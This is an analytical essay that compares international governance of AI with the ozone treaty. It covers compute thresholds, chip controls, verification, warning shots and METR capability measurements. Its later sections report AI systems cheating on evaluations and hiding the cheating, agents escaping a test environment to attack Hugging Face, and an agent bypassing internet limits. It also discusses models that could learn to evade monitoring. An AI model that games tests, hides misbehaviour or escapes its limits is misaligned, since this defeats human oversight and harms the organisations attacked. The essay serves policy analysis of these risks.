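How much of the job the substitute can do matters more. A refrigerator with thicker walls still keeps milk cold. A set of narrow systems would serve most people who use AI today, but not a company that wants to automate research in general, or an army that wants to out-plan its enemies. They want the same generality and autonomy that make a system dangerous. CFCs posed a similar problem, because the stability that made them useful also allowed them to reach the stratosphere. Chemists solved it by adding hydrogen, which makes a molecule break down sooner but leaves it stable enough for a refrigerator.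 Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can be general and autonomous enough for these users without being dangerous.

A substitute can also bring a new danger, as HFCs did. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if methods for getting more out of small, better-understood models leaked, those methods might make the largest models much more capable, so they propose vetting the research before sharing it, even with member countries.

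### Few producers, with much more to lose

AI looks a lot like CFCs in how few producers it has. About two dozen companies made CFCs. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by Hausenloy and colleagues, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. Infobae argues that this concentration makes AI more like nuclear weapons than like climate change, to which billions of people contribute.

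Regulating a few producers would give less control over AI than it did over CFCs, though, because software can be copied. A chemical company had to make every tonne it sold, so closing its factory ended the supply. Once an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough chips can run it. Chinese models of this kind already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Solomon suggested judging a technology by how hard a mistake would be to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades, but a company cannot recall a model at all once thousands of people have downloaded it.

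AI companies also have more at stake than CFC producers did. Solomon thinks the producers gave up CFCs partly because the chemicals were not a big earner. She doubts that AI companies will do the same, given "the enormous amounts of money that they see available to be made". OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, so they could survive limits on AI more easily, but they are spending heavily in the hope of earning much more from it later.

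How much a company loses also depends on how much of its product a rule covers:

revenue lost = product's share of revenue × share of the product that the rule bans

DuPont earned about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, so a complete ban meant losing that 2%. A company that earns all its revenue from AI would lose 10% if a rule banned a tenth of its sales, five times DuPont's loss. But a ban on superintelligence alone would cost it no revenue this year, because nobody sells superintelligence yet. This partly supports Miotti's case, though such a ban could still hurt the company because investors have paid for future products. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

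### Would any country gain by acting alone?

On EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Whether a country would gain from restricting AI by itself depends partly on how much of the danger comes from its own developers, and how much of their work foreign rivals would take over:

share of the danger removed = country's share × (1 − share that rivals replace)

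If American developers account for 80% of the danger, and rivals abroad would replace three-quarters of whatever they gave up, the United States could remove a fifth of the danger by acting alone (0.8 × 0.25). For ozone, acting alone would have brought the United States 38% of the benefit of the full treaty. These figures are fairly close, and if restricting AI cost as little as replacing CFCs, removing a fifth of the danger would be more than enough to justify acting alone.

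The sacrifice is harder to compare. Giving up the most capable AI could mean giving up economic growth and military strength, and how a government views that loss depends on whether it thinks anyone could control such a system. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. If he is right, a government loses nothing by refraining. Aza Raskin, Harris's co-host, imagined China banning uncontrollable systems first, which would free others to follow, though he said he didn't know how believable this was.

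A government that is less sure faces a gamble. If *p* is the chance of losing control, it gains on average from building the system when:

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

If a government counts the loss from building advanced AI as nine times the gain, the expected loss equals the expected gain when the chance of loss is 10%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would build, and one that puts it at 20% would not, even though they want the same things. The American case for cutting CFCs would have held despite far larger errors in the estimates. Decisions about AI are much more sensitive to disagreement about the harm.

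Views on the danger from AI differ widely. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is. In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about losing control of AI and a risk to all of humanity. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay with a similar warning, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet President Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". CFC producers spent years denying the danger of their product while governments came to accept it, whereas several AI producers describe the danger in stronger terms than the American government does.

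Public opinion may not settle the matter either. Solomon thinks AI is so new that people have little to compare it with. Harris suggested that AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, might make the danger feel personal, as skin cancer did for ozone depletion. But anger about companions would not necessarily lead to limits on the systems Miotti worries about.

### Catching a secret training run

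Monitoring stations could detect illegal CFC-11 emissions because the gas eventually mixes throughout the atmosphere. A company that trains a forbidden AI model releases nothing that can be detected this way, so inspectors would have to look for the computing hardware.

Most proposals therefore regulate compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The lowest thresholds in proposed international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside their proposed consortium and have cloud-computing providers enforce the limit. Scholefield and colleagues would allow training above a threshold, but with audits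 and a network of national institutes that could order a pause.

Miotti adds that large data centres use as much electricity as small cities and show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But how much a satellite can reveal depends on the threshold:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

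The table's figures assume a 100-day run on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. They also assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

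A satellite could spot the site in the bottom row. The site in the top row would fit inside an ordinary office building, so a limit of 10²⁴ would depend on records of who owns the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a directory of chips for this reason. Even at the largest sites, a satellite image shows the building and its power supply but doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

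Better algorithms make AI development harder to monitor every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves annually, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ in a little over three years, and newer chips will further reduce the hardware needed. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years, which is why he wants a ban soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to review thresholds once a year or even every couple of months. The Montreal Protocol's weightings did not need such frequent review, because better manufacturing methods do not make a tonne of CFC-11 more destructive.

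On-site inspection could fill some of the gap. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. START I, a nuclear arms treaty, let American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors keep a permanent watch on some of each other's missile factories and check any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one plan for checking compliance with the convention partly because it might reveal companies' secrets, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection. However, some AI developers now give independent evaluators the same access to models as their own staff have, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

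The ozone treaty could also succeed even if violations were detected slowly, because several years of illegal CFC-11 production did little damage. If the fear is that a single AI system could escape control, one undetected violation might be enough for that to happen, so an AI treaty would need much better verification than the Montreal Protocol has ever had.

### Chip controls as a trade ban

Governments that agreed to restrict AI would have more leverage over outsiders than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had. Any country with a modest chemical industry could make CFCs, so the protocol's trade ban worked mainly by closing export markets. Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that Nvidia designs most of them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that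 members deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to any country that stays outside the agreement or breaks its rules.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it does not offer to lift the restrictions if China joins an agreement, whereas a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining. It allows some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that limits on advanced chips would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept limits on AI and a strong reason to make its own chips, and the United States will lose its leverage once China can make them.

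Customs officers can't stop a downloaded model at the border as they could a refrigerator, so a ban on models would be weaker than a ban on chips. Models that companies keep on their own servers are easier to control. Miotti reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in 2026, the company had to disable them.

Payments could supplement the pressure, as they did through the Multilateral Fund. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing the consortium's scientific breakthroughs among all members, and Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies already offer help with peaceful uses. Sharing a medical discovery costs little, but compensation would be much harder to price. The Fund's donors could estimate the cost of refitting a known set of factories, but nobody can say what a country would lose by never building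 superintelligence.

### DuPont in 1986 and the AI companies in 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies asked for rules on their own industry. In a June essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests before release, independent audits and a government power to stop unsafe launches, according to Infobae. Regroup Playbook reports that he also backed a "global standards body" over the summer, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on international standards. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research.

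These appeals resemble DuPont's support for limits in some ways. DuPont wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, and AI executives likewise ask for common standards rather than slowing down alone. Najam thinks CFC limits also offered the market leaders the prospect of a few more decades without serious competition, and expensive tests could similarly protect today's AI leaders from smaller rivals. That possible advantage is a reason to examine the details of the executives' proposals but not to dismiss them, because DuPont's support was useful whatever its motives.

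The AI companies face less regulatory pressure than DuPont did. DuPont changed its position when it expected the American government to regulate CFCs anyway. The AI companies are making their proposals to a White House that prefers voluntary commitments, so they run little risk that it will act on them soon. DuPont also said it would stop making CFCs altogether if a certain condition was met. *Lessons from Ozone* gives a demanding version of that condition, requiring both a worldwide scientific consensus and action by regulators, but even that version committed DuPont to leaving the market. The AI leaders' proposals would let their companies continue at a more careful pace. DuPont could promise more because it had many other products to sell.

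### The rules in December 2026

The main American measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accompanying executive order mainly tells federal agencies to use the new term. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the order places no obligations on private parties, but that voluntary commitments like the accord can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct.

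In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration's AI task force met the signatories of an AI accord on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how companies supervise their models but, unlike the 1987 limits on CFCs, do not limit what anyone may build.

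The European Union and some American states have passed binding rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It lets the European Commission demand information, order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026. Developers anywhere must comply if they want European customers, which makes the Act the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. In the United States, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Differing state and foreign rules could eventually push companies to support a single standard, as the prospect of American limits did with DuPont. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report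 that differing national standards are already raising costs.

Any treaty like the Montreal Protocol would need the United States and China, which have only begun to talk. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes plans to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

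The Vienna Convention of 1985 didn't limit any chemical either, but governments at Vienna also resolved to aim for a binding protocol within two years. The American position makes a similar resolution on AI unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

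## Whether AI would give a clear warning in time

A serious accident could change the American position on AI. People who hope for this can point to the ozone hole, which probably made governments more willing to agree in 1987. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "I hope this year we get a warning shot." The alarming reading raises the worry that people might not notice a warning in time to prevent something worse, or that governments might not act on it.

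### Do warning shots lead to treaties?

The Option Space studied four cases: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It chose them because they are well documented, are often cited in debates about AI and led to different amounts of cooperation. To explain the differences, it uses the political scientist John Kingdon's framework, in which policy changes when people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution and the politics are favourable at the same time. Such moments pass quickly, so somebody has to have a proposal ready.

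The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. It led to no treaty, because the failures looked like ones the United States could fix by itself. It had large effects within the country, where the industry created its own inspection body and no company began building a new nuclear plant for decades. The accident was only part of the reason no new plants were started. AI Impacts, a research group that lists historical warning signs, notes that companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

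The Chernobyl accident led to two binding conventions within five months. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged, had the engineers and lawyers to draft a treaty quickly. But the conventions only require countries to report nuclear accidents and help one another afterwards. They don't limit reactors, so they required much less of governments than the Montreal Protocol did. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report serious incidents, which is roughly what the United States and China have begun to discuss.

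COVID-19 did far more harm than either accident, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined. The Option Space blames this on rivalry between governments and the dispute over where the virus came from. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting advanced AI, criticizes governments for not banning experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

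The Option Space concludes from these cases that warnings lead to treaties mainly when institutions, solutions and political support already exist, though it calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter". Four cases are too few to establish this conclusion, particularly since the study drew its conditions from the same cases it uses to support them. The conditions are also not sufficient. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, but governments agreed only to a non-binding plan.

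Optimists can also point to the years after the Second World War, when governments seriously proposed putting atomic energy under powerful international bodies. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* treats this as evidence that a disruptive technology and a sense of crisis can make radical ideas respectable. However, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a plan or settled what each would give up.

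The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It led to open letters, new AI safety institutes and a non-binding declaration at a British summit. Two years later, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and "action" had replaced "safety" in the name of the next big summit, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that an AI disaster would even alert governments to the right danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. The site still says politicians might use a minor disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if they already wanted a ban. It therefore agrees with *The Option Space* on the importance of preparation.

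### Are the instruments in range?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

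chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The number *k* sets how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR can estimate where this curve lies only if the model fails enough of the long tasks.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model can do half of all such tasks, its success rate on a sample of five has a standard error of:

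√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5) = 22 percentage points

Mythos could easily solve one of the five tasks, or four of them. AI performance had begun to get harder to measure before Mythos. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In June METR had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by finding hidden answers instead of solving the task. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. If horizons double every four months, this 24-fold range equals about 18 months of progress.

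This partly resembles NASA's trouble with the ozone hole. NASA's software flagged ozone readings below the range it was built for, and METR ran out of tasks hard enough to test the models. But NASA could check a strange reading against a ground station, while METR has to create its own reference by paying skilled people to spend days on a task. A model can also distort its own score by cheating, a problem NASA didn't have with ozone. And NASA was measuring the damage itself, while a long time horizon shows only what a model can do.

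METR also responded faster than NASA. It published its warning when it added the measurement, and by November it had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

Judgment remains harder to measure than coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR now rates the newest models as borderline on this work, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities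 "are getting harder to measure".

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's test was flawed from the start because its tasks are unrealistic and its human comparison group is small and biased. If he is right, adding longer tasks won't fix the test.

### Who notices, and how soon?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page analysis by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research.

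A detailed public account appeared six weeks after the attack, which is fast compared with the ozone case, where Halley's records alone usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge. But OpenAI was not the first to notice the attack. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, it went unnoticed for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

That weakens a reassurance METR had offered only weeks earlier. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and METR reasoned that such obvious misbehaviour meant people would catch more serious problems too. People did catch the July attack, but the victim raised the alarm. METR had also cautioned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. That caution now looks more important, and it means a period with few visible faults would be hard to interpret.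 Ozone researchers had faulty instruments, but they did not have to worry that a gas would behave better when measured, as an AI model might.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public may therefore have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened.

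Outsiders depend on the companies for most of this evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's June evaluation before publication. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details could help other developers go faster.

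That reason is plausible, and publishing the details might do harm. But withholding them leaves the public less able to check the evidence than in 1985, when British, Japanese and American scientists could each measure ozone over Antarctica without asking a chemical company. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

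### What followed the July attack

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got around limits on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

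Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Yet according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. This doesn't make his appeal insincere, since he wanted companies to slow down together, but it shows how little one company's alarm changes while its rivals keep going.

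Governments did less. After Mythos, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release, according to Miotti's essay for Persuasion. In July two members of Congress proposed the Frontier Act, which would require independent tests and prompt reports of serious incidents. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that the House then left to campaign for the midterm elections, so Congress was unlikely to consider either bill before January 2027. The White House accord that followed is also voluntary. Trump dismissed many of the dangers as things that "would never happen", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, another opinion article in Common Dreams.

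Warnings about AI may also have had less effect because many of the loudest come from people who build it, whereas Molina and Rowland did not sell CFCs. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it entrench American companies or worsen rivalry with China.

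This outcome fits the argument of The Option Space. The cause of the July attack was clear within about a week, but most people suffered no obvious harm, no body like the IAEA was ready to draft a treaty, and the American president opposed binding rules. However, five months is a short time to judge by. The Chernobyl conventions were completed in that time, but the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report of the ozone hole.

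### How much time would a warning give?

Active chlorine was growing by a little over 4% a year in the mid-1980s, so it rose by about 10% in those 28 months. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow 128-fold in the same period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a slower doubling time of seven months, which gives 16-fold growth. Neither figure measures danger directly, but a government that responded to AI at the speed of the Montreal negotiations would be regulating very different systems from the ones that had alarmed it.

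Whether that matters depends on how far apart the first clear warning and the point of no return are. If both depend on the length of task a model can do, the time between them is:

months to respond = doubling time × log₂(horizon at the point of no return ÷ horizon at the warning)

Nobody knows that ratio, so the table tries three values.

| Ratio of the two horizons | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
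|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 70 months | 40 months | 20 months |

Governments would need a ratio of more than 100 to have 28 months with a four-month doubling time. The last column is included because AI is beginning to speed up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave little weight to staff reports that AI made them 12 times as productive.

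Sceptics reply that these rates come from tests, not from real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter tasks. His point about the level is right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these success rates for agents working alone on its own research tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
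|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On this evidence, OpenAI's agents reach 50% success on real tasks of roughly two hours, far short of a working week. They still improved quickly. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at 50% success roughly doubled or more in seven months. Naam stresses that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

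For a company that wants to replace its researchers, a high success rate is essential. It matters less in an attack by many agents, where one success may be enough. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of success:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The real chance would be lower because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but Naam's figures are still less comforting about attacks like this than about jobs.

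An error in the level of METR's chart would also make little difference to the timing. METR (2026) estimated that, because task lengths are uncertain, the horizons of leading models might need to be cut by about 30%, and could not rule out 60%. At a four-month doubling time, even a 60% cut sets the trend back by only about five months. A slower growth rate would make a much bigger difference, which is why the 80% figures matter.

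### Could the world recover?

The AI incidents of 2026 were easier to reverse than ozone depletion. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it identified them, while much of the CFC-12 released in the 1980s is still in the air.

The claim that AI could do permanent damage is about more capable systems. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence able to defeat humanity would not first make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down. Any useful warning would have to come from a weaker system, and companies could dismiss its failure as a fault they knew how to fix. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also spoke in September of "irreversible change", though he meant AI's broader effects on society.

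That argument assumes that AI will reach such a level and that danger will not appear gradually on the way. METR's findings make the first assumption harder to dismiss. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The July attack counts somewhat against the second assumption, because agents far short of superintelligence caused an alarming incident that people could study. With ozone, governments could act late and still see recovery within a century. If AI carries even a small chance of permanent loss, they would have to act on weaker evidence than they had in 1987.

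### What would correspond to bromine?

Crutzen feared bromine because it would have damaged the ozone layer before chemists knew what to look for. None of the writers on AI discussed here compares AI to bromine, so what follows is inference.

A possible counterpart is an improvement that the usual instruments miss. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training:

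log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next)

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, METR's estimated time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, roughly 90-fold. Mowshowitz attributes this gain to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Differences in how the models divide up text may have distorted the perplexity comparison, and plenty of other tests showed the progress. Still, a regulator who watched only pretraining would have seen almost no progress.

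An AI system that could hide misbehaviour from testers would be worse than a bromine industry in one respect, because it could suppress the warning itself. Bromine would have caused visible ozone loss sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating, according to The Decoder, but METR detected enough of it to distrust the results.

Bromine is a poorer analogy for AI that speeds up AI research. It would have made each atom more destructive without making the industry grow faster. Faster research shortens the doubling time of AI time horizons, so they grow more during each month of delay. Over a year's delay, they would grow eightfold if they doubled every four months and 64-fold if they doubled every two.

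AI also differs from CFCs because researchers have been looking for dangers from it. METR exists to test for dangerous abilities, whereas nobody worried about chlorine in the stratosphere before 1974. But people can look for a danger and still misjudge its size. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. This misjudgment is closer to the Antarctic surprise than to Crutzen's bromine world, because ozone scientists in the early 1980s were also watching for a loss and had underestimated it.
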